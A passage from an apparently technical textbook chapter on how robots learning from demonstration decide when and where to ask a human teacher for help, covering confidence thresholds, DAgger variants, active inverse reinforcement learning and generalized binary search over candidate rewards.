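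- When the regions overlap, the threshold can be too lenient, and the robot acts where it should ask.
- When one action's demonstrations are tightly grouped and another's are spread out, a value that suits one can be wrong for the other. In their example, 42% of the points for the second action fell below the threshold.

Their method calculates a confidence threshold for each decision boundary in the classifier. It trains the classifier on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and sets each threshold to the average confidence of the test points that the boundary misclassifies. Suppose the classifier wrongly chooses "left" for three test points, with confidences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.74. The threshold for "left" is then 0.63. If the classifier never wrongly chooses "forward", the threshold for "forward" is 0, and the robot goes forward without asking whenever the classifier chooses "forward"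 in a familiar state.

With an average as the threshold, the robot can still act wrongly without asking, since another mistake made with a confidence of 0.74 would be above the threshold. Chernova and Veloso use the average so that a few noisy points do not determine the threshold, and suggest the maximum for designers who want a more cautious robot.

No threshold catches an error that the robot makes with high confidence in a state that seems familiar, so the teacher watches the robot and can correct it afterward. The robot stores the state in which it chose each action and attaches the correction to that state. For instance, if it drives up too close behind another car, the teacher can indicate that it should have changed lanes earlier. A correction is more informative than a penalty because it gives the right action.

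### Five ways to teach a simulated driver

Chernova and Veloso tested these ideas on a simulated motorway. The robot's car travelled at 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph, and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. The researchers compared five ways of collecting demonstrations:

| Method | Demonstrations | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chooses what to demonstrate | 1,300 | 2.7% |
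| Robot asks, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Robot asks, with a threshold for each boundary | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher only corrects mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Full method: robot asks and teacher corrects | 703 | 0% |

The collision rate is the share of 1,000 time steps that the car spent touching another car. The teacher had no collisions, and a car that always drove straight down the middle lane would have had a rate of 30%. Every method started with the same 300 demonstrations from about a minute of continuous driving. The robot with several thresholds needed 204 more demonstrations, while the teacher who chose for herself gave 1,000 more.

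Without corrections, the remaining collisions usually happened when the car changed lanes too close to another vehicle. By the time the cars touched, the robot had already made its mistake, so a demonstration of what to do next came too late. Corrections solved this problem. In the full method, the robot's requests produced 83% of the demonstrations overall, but corrections made up 73% of the last hundred.

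Training with corrections alone took 156 fewer demonstrations than the full method. Chernova and Veloso attribute the difference to requests in states where the robot would have acted correctly anyway. But a robot that never asks has to make its mistakes before anyone can correct them. It had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the full method. The full method therefore needed about 1.7 extra demonstrations for each collision it avoided, which would be worth it for a real car but not for a simulated one. Corrections also required the teacher's constant attention, and the researchers slowed the simulator from 5 to 2 frames per second so that she could make them accurately.

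All the results come from a single teacher, who was one of the authors and knew which method she was testing. This matters most for the comparison between demonstrations the robot chose and those the teacher chose. The 1,300 demonstrations she chose reflect how well she guessed what the robot needed to see without information about its confidence. Another teacher might have guessed better, or stopped sooner, since performance had levelled off after about 1,100 demonstrations.

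The comparison between one threshold and several depends less on the teacher, because the robot chose the states in both cases and the researchers reported the best fixed threshold they tried. But one final figure for each method does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. The gap between collision rates of 1.9% and 2.7% is eight time steps, or 1.6 seconds of contact, which could be a single bump.

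The experiment therefore suggests only that, for this task and this teacher, requests based on confidence found useful demonstrations efficiently and corrections dealt with errors that those requests missed. It did not test how quickly people who do not build robots would teach one, or how they would feel about the interruptions, and Chernova and Veloso leave that to later work. The robot must also be able to stop safely while it waits for an answer, which is harder on a real motorway than in a simulator that pauses for each request.

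### When two actions are equally good

Suppose the coffee robot finds a chair in its way on an open floor. Going left is as good as going right, so the teacher sometimes goes left and sometimes right. After ten demonstrations, five in each direction, the classifier's confidence in "left" is about 0.5. After a hundred, it might be 0.52. If the threshold for "left" is 0.63, the robot stops and asks for a demonstration every time it meets the chair, because the demonstrations never raise its confidence above the threshold.

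The robot is treating uncertainty about what the teacher will do as uncertainty about what the robot itself should do. If both ways round the chair are equally good, the teacher's answer cannot improve the robot's choice, so its value of information is zero. The learner in Bajgar and colleagues' grid world made the same mistake when it kept requesting demonstrations from the jail.

*Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* (Chernova, 2009) uses option classes to handle conflicting demonstrations. If some demonstrations near a chair go left and others go right, the robot creates a new class for "left or right". The classifier can assign states near the chair to this class with high confidence, so the robot stops asking and picks one of the two actions at random.

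An option class works only if the actions are interchangeable. Suppose the teacher goes right whenever a child is sitting on the left, but the robot's sensors do not detect children. The demonstrations again mix left and right in states that look identical to the robot. An option class would then make the robot choose at random where the teacher had a good reason for each choice. The Aibo had a similar problem when it could not tell whether it was seeking the ball or trapping it. The robot needs an additional sensor reading or has to ask the teacher's reasons, because more demonstrations of the same kind will not help.

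With continuous actions, the robot may fail without asking for a demonstration. If some demonstrations steer left around a chair and others steer right, a regression that averages them sends the robot straight into it. The Gaussian process is confident in this action because many demonstrations are nearby. In *(Machine) Learning Robot Control Policies*, Grollman and Jenkins acknowledge that their method assumes a single correct action for each input. Grollman's thesis later replaced the single function with several overlapping ones and let the algorithm decide how many to use. On robot soccer tasks, these policies were much better than those from a single function, though still not as skilful as the demonstrator.

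### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A policy that copies a teacher well can still perform badly, because its own errors take it to states that the teacher never visited. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 states that the teacher would pass through, and the task takes 100 steps. If each mistake had no further consequences, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per attempt. But if it gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it would average about 5. If the task takes 200 steps, that average rises to about 19.

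Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result that a policy with error rate ε on the teacher's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. More demonstrations from the teacher may not help, because a competent teacher rarely gets into trouble and so rarely shows how to recover.

Their solution is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

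1. Train a policy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the teacher what action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

The training data then include the states that the robot's own mistakes lead to. After enough rounds, and under some conditions on the learning method, at least one of the policies has an expected cost of at most the teacher's plus uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can quickly recover from any mistake, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T rather than T². If a mistake is irreversible, such as spilling the coffee, u can be as large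 as T, and the guarantee is no better than for ordinary copying.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy trained only on a person's laps kept falling off, and adding more laps did not help because they were all similar. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles because the program's demonstrations never included a jump from there. DAgger's policies reached such positions during training and learned to get past the obstacles.

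DAgger asks about every state the robot visits, so its questions cover the right states, but it does not try to save the teacher's time. An ordinary active learner could choose among these states, but the usual theory assumes a fixed source of items, and a robot visits different states whenever its policy changes. A reduction solves this by turning the problem into a series of ordinary active learning problems. While the policy stays fixed, the states it visits can serve as a pool, from which a standard active learner selects the ones worth asking about. The robot then updates its policy and collects a new pool. Judah, Fern, Dietterich and Tadepalli developed reductions of this kind in *Active Imitation Learning* (2014), which let designers apply existing query rules and some of their theory to imitation.

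### Who hands over control, and when

Later versions of DAgger differ in who decides when the teacher steps in. In SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho, 2016), the robot also learns a classifier that predicts whether it is safe for the policy to act. When the classifier predicts that it is unsafe, the teacher takes control until it is safe again, and the robot trains on what the teacher did. This reduces the number of labels, but the designer has to maintain and tune the classifier, and a cautious one still interrupts the teacher often.

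In HG-DAgger (2019), a human teacher watches the robot and takes over when they judge that the policy is struggling. The system also learns a safety threshold based on uncertainty, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). An attentive person can recognise trouble that a confidence score would miss, but someone has to watch the robot all the time, which becomes impractical with a large fleet.

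EnsembleDAgger, also from 2019, returns the decision to the robot. It trains several policies on the same task and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. ThriftyDAgger (2021) uses disagreement to detect novel states and also estimates risk from a learned prediction of whether the robot will succeed. The robot asks for help if a state is novel or risky. The designer chooses how often the robot should ask, and the method sets its thresholds to match.

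Two methods avoid fixing that rate in advance. With *ASkDAgger* (2025), the designer chooses a success rate for the robot and teacher together, and the robot asks more often when its own success rate falls below this target. The calculation assumes the teacher is always right. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a model of when people choose to intervene, and uses it to request less help as the robot improves.

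Disagreement among policies has the same weakness as a classifier's confidence. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, point out that policies can still disagree in familiar states where several actions are valid, which leads to unnecessary questions. Their method, CRSAIL, decides whether to ask based only on how unfamiliar a state is. Its test resembles Chernova and Veloso's distance threshold, but it measures the distance to the fifth-nearest demonstrated state, so that one stray demonstration does not make a region look familiar.

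CRSAIL sets its threshold from the distances that the first policy encounters. The researchers chose a level at which the robot would initially ask the teacher about 93% to 95% of the states it visited, and then kept it fixed. As the teacher's answers add demonstrations, fewer states are far from one and the robot asks less. Resetting the threshold during training would have kept the robot asking at about the same rate even after it had learned the task. The robot also finishes each attempt before asking, so the teacher never has to take control in a hurry.

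The researchers compared the methods on three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object with an arm, and hopping on one leg. The table gives the total number of questions as a percentage of DAgger's total.

| Task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Pushing | 54.2% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
| Hopping | 86.2% | 27.6% | 36.7% |

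CRSAIL asked the fewest questions on the first two tasks and reached the teacher's level in every run. In the hopping task, the teacher often fell after a few hops, so its demonstrations included many failures. This made unfamiliarity a poorer guide to when to ask, because a state could be close to the demonstrations and still be one the robot should have avoided. ThriftyDAgger asked fewer questions than CRSAIL in the hopping task, but it did not always ask enough in the pushing task, where only one run in five reached the teacher's level when it started with the largest set of demonstrations.

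A trained program answered all of these questions with exact joint forces. The experiment therefore shows how much redundant data each rule avoids, but not how much human effort it saves. A person might find a few minutes of continuous control easier than answering hundreds of separate questions about what force to apply. Chernova and Veloso had already begun training their driver with continuous demonstrations because frequent pauses are harder on the teacher.

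### Help requests by recent robot policies

Many robot policies of 2025 and 2026 are vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They do not give a simple probability for each action, so designers need another way to detect low confidence.

*Diff-DAgger* (2025) measures the uncertainty of a diffusion policy, which produces a movement by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The uncertainty score is the error the policy makes when it removes noise from its own proposed action. *VR-DAgger* (2026) also uses the policy's uncertainty. It lets a simulated robot run on its own, picks out the stretches where uncertainty was high, and gives them to a person to correct in virtual reality. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) distinguishes unclear instructions, which the robot can resolve by asking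 a question in words, from movements the policy cannot perform, for which it requests physical help.

Scores that come from a policy usually need new thresholds every time the policy changes, which in DAgger is after every round. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, avoid this by measuring progress on the task instead. A separate model, trained on many tasks, watches the camera images and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help in two situations:

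- Progress falls steadily over the last 75 steps, by at least 0.05 in total. This happens when the robot drops an object, for example.
- Progress shows no upward trend over the last 225 steps, as when the robot keeps missing its grasp.

Errors in the progress model affect only when the robot asks, because the robot still learns its actions from the teacher.

The best settings for this rule achieved a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures in which the robot asks for help and the share of successes in which it does not. Settings tuned on three tasks usually worked on a fourth with no average loss of accuracy, although the robot asked about 7% later. On another task, however, one group of settings lost 11 percentage points.

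The researchers then used the same settings on a real robot arm, and a person gave the corrections by remote control. The table shows how often the robot succeeded without help before training and after two rounds of corrections.

| Task | Start | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
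| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Average success over the four tasks rose from 49% to 64% with Reward-DAgger, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger and 55% for Diff-DAgger. Each figure in the table comes from 20 attempts, so a five-point difference is one attempt. Reward-DAgger's overall lead is encouraging, but the results for individual tasks are too noisy to rank the methods. Li and colleagues report that ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often interrupted attempts that were going well, especially in early rounds.

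With Reward-DAgger, the robot asks only after its progress has stalled for long enough, so it may fumble for several seconds first. That is too late for a robot carrying hot coffee, which needs to ask before it drops the cup. Li and colleagues accept that this delay makes the method unsuitable for high-risk work or for failures that are hard to undo.

Asking earlier is not always better for learning. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one policy to open a drawer and grasp an object in an unfamiliar position. The teacher took over at a fixed step and finished the task, and every copy learned from the same number of teacher actions. The trained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the teacher took over immediately, and 78% when the teacher waited until step 80. With early takeovers, much of the teaching covered opening the drawer, which the robot could already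 do. A takeover can also come too late, so that the teacher has to undo an error first and the robot never sees the difficult part done properly.

TimelyDAgger decides when the robot should ask for help by monitoring signals inside the policy network. These signals pass from the part that interprets the images and instruction to the part that produces movements. The method learns the main patterns in these signals from successful demonstrations, and the robot asks for help when the current signals depart from those patterns by more than a threshold γ.

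The robot then adjusts γ according to what the teacher does first. If the teacher reverses the robot's last movement, the request came too late, and the robot lowers γ so that it asks sooner next time. If the teacher does what the policy would have done, the request came too early, and the robot raises γ. Such redundant requests added to the demonstrations in Chernova and Veloso's full method, but here the robot also uses them as evidence for setting the threshold.

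In simulation, Zhao and colleagues compared TimelyDAgger with complete demonstrations, Diff-DAgger and a human-gated version of DAgger in 15 combinations of task and policy. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13. In one cube-stacking task, its policy succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 34% for Diff-DAgger and 29% for the human-gated version.

A program played the teacher in these tests, and in the human-gated version it followed a fixed rule to take over only after a failure. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about an attentive person who can see trouble coming. The researchers also had a real robot plug a cable into a board that they had moved from its usual place. TimelyDAgger again did best, but this evidence is weaker than the simulations because the researchers reported selected runs of 30 consecutive attempts.

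## Asking where to demonstrate in order to learn a reward

The robots in the previous section asked for help in states they had reached, because they needed to know what to do there. A robot that is learning a reward can also ask about states it has never visited. For example, the teacher's choice of action at a kitchen door may show how much they mind the robot passing close to people, which matters in every other room too. The robot therefore has to search all the states for the one where the teacher's answer would be most useful.

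*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) presented the first algorithm for choosing where to ask for demonstrations. The robot starts with a few demonstrated actions, then picks further states and asks the teacher what they would do there. As in Ramachandran and Amir's method, the robot knows how its actions change the state, assumes a Boltzmann-rational teacher, and keeps a posterior over reward functions.

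### From uncertain rewards to uncertain actions

The posterior is a single distribution over whole reward functions. Its entropy measures how much the robot still has to learn about the reward, but it is the same for every state, so the robot cannot use it to choose where to ask. The teacher may also act the same way under all the rewards the robot considers possible. In a corridor where the only possible action is to go forward, the teacher goes forward whatever the reward is, so the robot learns nothing by asking there.

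In Lopes and colleagues' method, the robot draws N rewards from the posterior. For each one, it solves the MDP and computes π(s, a), the probability that a teacher with this reward would take action a in state s. If all the sampled rewards give "left" a probability of about 0.9 in some state, the teacher's answer there will hardly favour one reward over another. If the probabilities range from near 0 to near 1, the answer will strongly favour some rewards over others.

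To measure this spread, the robot divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins and finds μₛₐ(k), the share of sampled rewards whose π(s, a) falls in bin k. The score of a state is the entropy of these shares, averaged over the |A| actions:

H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μₛₐ(k) log μₛₐ(k).

The whole method is a loop:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior, given all the answers so far.
2. Compute the teacher's action probabilities under each sampled reward.
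3. Calculate H̄(s) for every state.
4. Ask the teacher for an action in the state with the highest score, add the answer to the data, and return to step 1.

Suppose the coffee robot assigns equal probability to w = 0 and w = 2, assumes β = 1 and uses ten bins. It can ask about the doorway, about a chair that the teacher can pass equally well on either side, or about a corridor with one way forward.

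| Place and action | Probability if w = 0 | Probability if w = 2 | Entropy of the teacher's next action | Score H̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway, wide route | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Chair, left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Corridor, forward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that looked for uncertainty about the teacher's next action, like the one that keeps asking about the jail in Bajgar and colleagues' grid world, would be as likely to ask about the chair as about the doorway. But H̄ is zero at the chair because both rewards put the probability of "left" in the same bin.

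The score is only a rough guide to how much information an answer will provide. With a very careless teacher (β = 0.1), the two probabilities for the wide route are 0.475 and 0.525. They fall in different bins, so the doorway still scores 1 bit, but the answer would provide only about 0.002 bits of information about w. The rule can also choose a state where the robot already knows the best action and is unsure only how strongly the teacher prefers it, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) show in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

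### Solving fewer MDPs

Sampling the rewards takes most of the computation. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler moves between neighbouring points on a grid of possible reward functions, visiting more probable ones more often. The robot has to solve an MDP for each sample, and the number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown reward values. In one problem with 100 states, the sampler needed about 12,000 samples. The robot also has to update the posterior after every round of questions.

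Lopes and colleagues therefore proposed a version that needs less computation. The robot first uses gradient ascent to find the single reward that best explains the data, repeatedly adjusting the reward in the direction that makes the teacher's actions more likely. It then samples only rewards close to that one and uses them to calculate H̄. In the 100-state problem this took about 50 gradient steps and 20 samples, so the robot solved about 70 MDPs instead of 12,000.

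This shortcut works best when the posterior has a single peak. If two very different rewards explain the data equally well, the robot will find one of them and sample only rewards close to it. Those samples may agree about what the teacher would do in a state where the two rewards differ, so the robot would see no reason to ask for a demonstration there.

### A search along a line

In Lopes and colleagues' simplest example, 21 states lie in a row, spaced 0.1 apart from −1 to 1, and the robot can step left or right. It knows that the reward at position x has the form θ₁(x − θ₂)² but not the values of θ₁ and θ₂. The true reward is −(x − 0.15)², which is highest at 0.15, so the best action is always to step towards that point.

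The teacher first demonstrates the best actions in the three states at each end, stepping right from the left end and left from the right end. These demonstrations show that θ₁ is negative, so the reward has a peak, and that the peak is between −0.8 and 0.8. The robot does not yet know the best action in the 15 states in between, so the switch from "right" to "left" could come in any of 16 places.

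| Position the robot asks about | Best action | Places left for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 8 |
| 0.3 | left | 3 |
| 0.1 | right | 2 |
| 0.2 | left | 1 |

After these four answers the robot had the optimal policy. Exact bisection would have asked about 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and would also have needed four answers. Nobody programmed the robot to bisect the line, but the middle of the remaining range scores highest because the sampled rewards disagree most there about which way to step. The second question was slightly off centre, perhaps because the 400 sampled rewards only approximate the posterior.

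The answers determine the policy but not the reward. Any peak between 0.1 and 0.2 would make the same actions best, as would a reward ten times as large.

Lopes and colleagues also tried the method on a "puddle world", a square that the robot has to cross to reach a goal while avoiding a puddle. The robot had to learn where the goal and the puddle were, and how large the reward and the penalty were. It asked about ten states at a time, and in the run they describe, these were mostly around the goal and the puddle. They did not compare this run with random questions, so it shows only that the rule chose sensible places to ask.

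### Why shared structure matters

Lopes and colleagues made that comparison in two grid worlds, using the version of their method that needs less computation. The robot could move north, south, east or west from each cell. They measured how far the learned policy was from the teacher's and averaged this distance over 50 trials.

- **One unknown goal.** In a 15 × 15 grid, the robot knew that a single cell gave a reward but not which one. By choosing its questions, it reached the same error with about a third as many answers as it needed when asking at random.
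- **An unknown reward in every cell.** In a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had its own reward between 0 and 1. Choosing the questions gave no clear advantage, and any small gain was not worth the extra computation.

In the first grid, one unknown determines the best action in all 225 cells, so an answer in one cell gives information about the others. If an error-free teacher says "north" in the central cell, the goal must be further north (unless it is the central cell itself), which rules out more than half the grid. An answer of "east" in the top left corner rules out only the 15 cells of the first column. A robot that asks at random therefore wastes many of its questions on cells where the answer rules out little.

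In the second grid, an answer in one cell reveals little about the rest. Lopes and colleagues explain that a reward with a free value in every state can produce any policy. With four actions in each of 100 cells, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies, and identifying one takes 200 bits. A choice among four actions provides at most 2 bits, so the robot would need at least 100 answers, one for each cell, regardless of the order in which it asks.

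This argument is slightly too strong for a grid with one reward per cell. Two cells that touch at a corner share two neighbours. If moves always succeed, a teacher who prefers to enter one of these neighbours rather than the other from the first cell has the same preference in the second. Some policies are therefore impossible, and an answer in one cell gives a little information about the cells around it. This may partly explain the results Bajgar and colleagues found in a 7 × 7 grid with an independent random reward in every cell. In this grid, choosing starting states for demonstrations by their information gain about the reward led to better policies than choosing them at random. A simpler rule, choosing the state with the most uncertain action values, was no better than random. The choice of rule thus seems to matter more when there is little structure to exploit.

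Designers can supply structure in several ways. The coffee robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, so an answer about the person's comfort in the doorway changes what the robot should do wherever people are nearby. Lopes and colleagues also suggest a prior under which neighbouring states are likely to have similar rewards. With this prior, the robot can learn about states it has not asked about, even though each state has its own reward.

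The structure can also be in the learner's model of behaviour. Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, assume that a teacher pursues a series of subgoals, and that nearby states tend to share one. They tested this model on randomly generated MDPs with 100 states and ten actions, using a simulated teacher that chose the best action 90% of the time. The learner asked about states where it was uncertain of the teacher's next action, and the researchers tried three measures of that uncertainty. With each measure, the learner learned faster than it did with random questions, on average over 200 runs.

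Assuming a structure for the reward helps only if the assumption is roughly right. A robot that assumes a single goal will quickly become confident about where it is, even if the teacher has two. Lopes and colleagues showed how much a good assumption can help, but they always gave the robot the correct form of the reward, so they did not test the effect of a wrong one.

### Splitting a list of candidates

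On a line, the robot can halve the possibilities because they come in order. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies a similar method for possibilities with no such order. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each predicting a yes or no answer to every question. It asks the question on which the remaining hypotheses split most evenly, then removes those that predicted the wrong answer.

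*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) extended this search to questions with more than two answers and applied it to learning rewards. Its algorithm, GBS-IRL, first draws a list of candidate rewards from the prior. It then solves the MDP for each candidate and records which actions are best in each state. If two candidates have the same best actions in every state, it keeps only one of them.

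For each candidate r, let hᵣ(s, a) be 1 if action a is best in state s, and −1 otherwise. With p(r) as the current probability of each candidate, the score of a state is

W(s) = maxₐ Σᵣ p(r) hᵣ(s, a),

and the robot asks about the state where W is lowest. If every candidate has exactly one best action in each state, the sum for an action is 2P − 1, where P is the probability that this action is best. A state where two actions each have probability 0.5 scores 0, and one where the leading action has probability 0.9 scores 0.8. The robot therefore asks where its favourite action has the least support. If all the actions in a state are equally good under every candidate, as in the jail, the state gets the highest possible score of 1 and the robot never asks about it.

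A robot using GBS-IRL may have to describe to the teacher a situation that neither of them is in, whereas Chernova and Veloso's robot asks only about its current state.

Sometimes no state splits the candidates evenly. The robot may be confident in every state but favour different actions in two groups of states, even though only one candidate distinguishes between them. That candidate must then hold a large share of the probability. The first version of GBS-IRL then picks one of the two groups at random and asks for a demonstration there, which tests whether that candidate is right.

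Teachers make mistakes, so GBS-IRL never removes a candidate completely. It assumes that the teacher gives the best action with probability g and each of the other actions with probability e. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every candidate that agrees with the answer by g and the probability of every other candidate by e, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose there are eight equally likely candidates and two actions, and three questions each split the candidates in half in a different way. With a teacher who never errs, three answers would identify the right candidate. With g = 0.9, the candidate that agrees with all three answers has a probability of 0.9³, or 73%, so the robot has to keep asking. If one of the answers was wrong, the true candidate still has a probability of about 8%, which later answers can raise.

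Nowak also considered asking every question several times and taking the majority answer. This generally takes more questions than updating the probabilities after each answer. Both approaches assume that errors in repeated answers are independent. But a person who has misunderstood a question is likely to repeat the mistake, and asking again would then make the robot more confident in the wrong candidate.

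### How many answers the search needs

Melo and Lopes proved that after t answers, the probability that GBS-IRL's leading candidate is wrong is at most M(1 − λ)ᵗ, where M is the number of candidates. The robot therefore finds the right one with probability at least 1 − δ once

t ≥ (1/λ) ln(M/δ).

The number of answers in this bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as in binary search. The constant λ depends on the teacher's errors and on how well the questions can divide the candidates. If the error rates are the same in all states, it is

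λ = (g − e)(g₀/g − e₀/e) × min{(1 − c)/2, 1/4},

where g₀ and e₀ are the teacher's true probabilities, and g and e are the ones the robot assumes. The coherence parameter c is close to 1 if some candidate recommends the same action almost everywhere, and lower if the robot can find a mix of states in which no candidate favours one action too heavily.

For example, suppose there are 500 candidates and two actions, c is at most 0.5, and the teacher is right 90% of the time but the robot cautiously assumes 75%. Then λ = 0.1, and 93 answers are enough to find the right candidate with 95% probability. Doubling the list to 1,000 candidates adds only seven answers, and 169 are enough for a million. But if c is 0.9, the bound for 500 candidates rises to 461 answers.

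The bound holds under four conditions:

- The true reward, or one with the same best actions, is on the list of candidates.
- Every candidate has exactly one best action in each state.
- The robot assumes that the teacher makes more errors than they really do. If its estimate is exactly right, the formula gives λ = 0 and the bound guarantees nothing.
- The states are "1-neighborly". This means that the robot can get from any state to any other through a chain of states in which each step changes the best action under at most one candidate.

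The 21 states in a row meet the last condition if the list has one candidate for each place where the switch could come, because each step along the row then passes the switching point of at most one candidate. Melo and Lopes point out that the condition fails if the list includes every possible policy, which is also the case where choosing questions helps little. With 4¹⁰⁰ candidates, ln M is about 139, and it grows in proportion to the number of states, so the logarithm no longer keeps the formula's result small.

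A search can still be fast when the states are not 1-neighborly. Nowak's analysis also covers chains in which up to k hypotheses change at each step, but its bound on the number of questions grows with k. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) gives examples in which k is at least on the order of the square root of the number of hypotheses, so the bound is very loose. The paper proposes a different condition for such problems.

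A more practical problem is that a state can have several best actions, which happens in most grids. Any route to a goal in the north-east, for example, may start by going either north or east. Then c can easily reach 1, which makes the bound useless. Melo and Lopes therefore give another version of the algorithm, which tries to find only one good action in each state. It stops when every state has some action with a score above a threshold that the designer chooses. A threshold of 0.9 means the robot is at least 95% sure of one good action in every state. This is often all a robot needs to act, although it may leave several rewards on the list.

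Later guarantees concern other goals. Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations a robot needs before its policy is probably close to optimal, again with a teacher who makes mistakes. Their bound does not need a list of candidates, but it grows with the square of the number of states. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the demonstration's conditions, such as an object's friction, and proves how quickly the learned reward becomes useful under all the available conditions. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so its result also relies on shared structure.

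### Tests of the candidate search

Melo and Lopes tested GBS-IRL with 500 candidate rewards and a simulated teacher whose answers were wrong 10% of the time. In each environment, they ran 200 trials of 100 questions each. They compared it with two other active methods. Imitation query-by-committee, from Judah, Fern and Dietterich, asks about the states where the candidates' recommended actions have the highest entropy. Expected myopic gain, from Cohn, Durfee and Singh, estimates how much the robot would gain from each possible answer in each state.

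In random MDPs with ten states, GBS-IRL matched the teacher's actions slightly more often than the other two methods, but this made little difference to how well the robot performed the task. Melo and Lopes left expected myopic gain out of the larger tests because it took many times longer to compute. With 50 or 100 states, query-by-committee got worse as the number of actions rose from five to ten, while GBS-IRL was less affected. According to Melo and Lopes, this is because query-by-committee counts disagreement over all the actions, including poor ones, whereas GBS-IRL concentrates on finding one good action.

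The two methods performed about equally well in three larger environments. One was a motorway with 16,875 states, where the robot had to avoid other cars and keep off the shoulder. GBS-IRL needed about 10 answers there to identify the right candidate. It needed about 20 in a maze of 900 states, where the only reward was at the goal and many candidates implied the same actions in much of the maze. The number of states therefore mattered less than how much the candidates differed.

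These small numbers depend heavily on the list. Nine error-free yes-or-no answers are enough to tell 512 candidates apart, however many states there are. The list also creates structure that the environment may not have. Even in a random MDP, an answer in one state makes some candidates less likely, which changes what the robot expects in all the other states. The true reward was always on the list, so the experiments do not show what happens when it is missing.

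They also do not show how much the robot saves by choosing its questions, because the main comparisons did not include randomly chosen questions. They do not test the bound either, because two of its conditions did not hold. The robot knew the teacher's exact error rate, and the environments often had several best actions in a state.

Melo and Lopes also considered asking for rewards instead of actions, for teachers who find it easier to judge a situation than to show what to do in it. The robot first finds the state where knowing the best action would help it most. It then asks the teacher for the reward at whichever state would best distinguish between candidate reward functions that imply different actions in the first state. In a 19 × 10 grid with a reward only at the goal, this worked slightly better than asking at random, but both were slow because the answer is zero almost everywhere.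 When the researchers added intermediate rewards leading towards the goal, the robot learned very quickly even from random questions.

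## Knowing the reward and acting well

A robot can learn a lot about a reward without getting any better at its task. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a robot that collects food in a small grid and can make only four moves. Only two routes could plausibly be best. Both collect the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot can choose between them once it knows how much its user values the apple and the corn. A learner that tries to estimate every part of the reward equally well would divide its questions about evenly among all four items.

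Lopes and colleagues' score and Melo and Lopes's search both send the robot to states where candidate rewards predict different actions by the teacher. Neither accounts for how bad a wrong action would be there, or whether the robot is likely to reach the state. Other methods choose questions by their effect on the robot's behaviour, which is harder to compute.

### When the robot already knows the best action

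Bajgar and colleagues criticise Lopes and colleagues' rule using an example with two states and two actions in each. Only immediate rewards matter, and the teacher is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2.

In state s₁, the first action's reward is 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other action's reward is 1, so the first action is certainly better. The teacher would take it with probability 0.9997 if its reward is 5 and 0.999994 if its reward is 7. These are two different policies, and the robot assigns them equal probability, so its entropy over the teacher's policy is 1 bit.

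In state s₀, the robot does not know which action is better. Each action's reward is 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 with probability 0.9, independently of the other's.

| Rewards in s₀ | Probability | Teacher's probability of taking the first action |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| First action better by 1 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Second action better by 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The entropy over these three policies is 0.860 bits. A robot that asked wherever policy entropy was highest would therefore ask at s₁, where no answer could change what it does.

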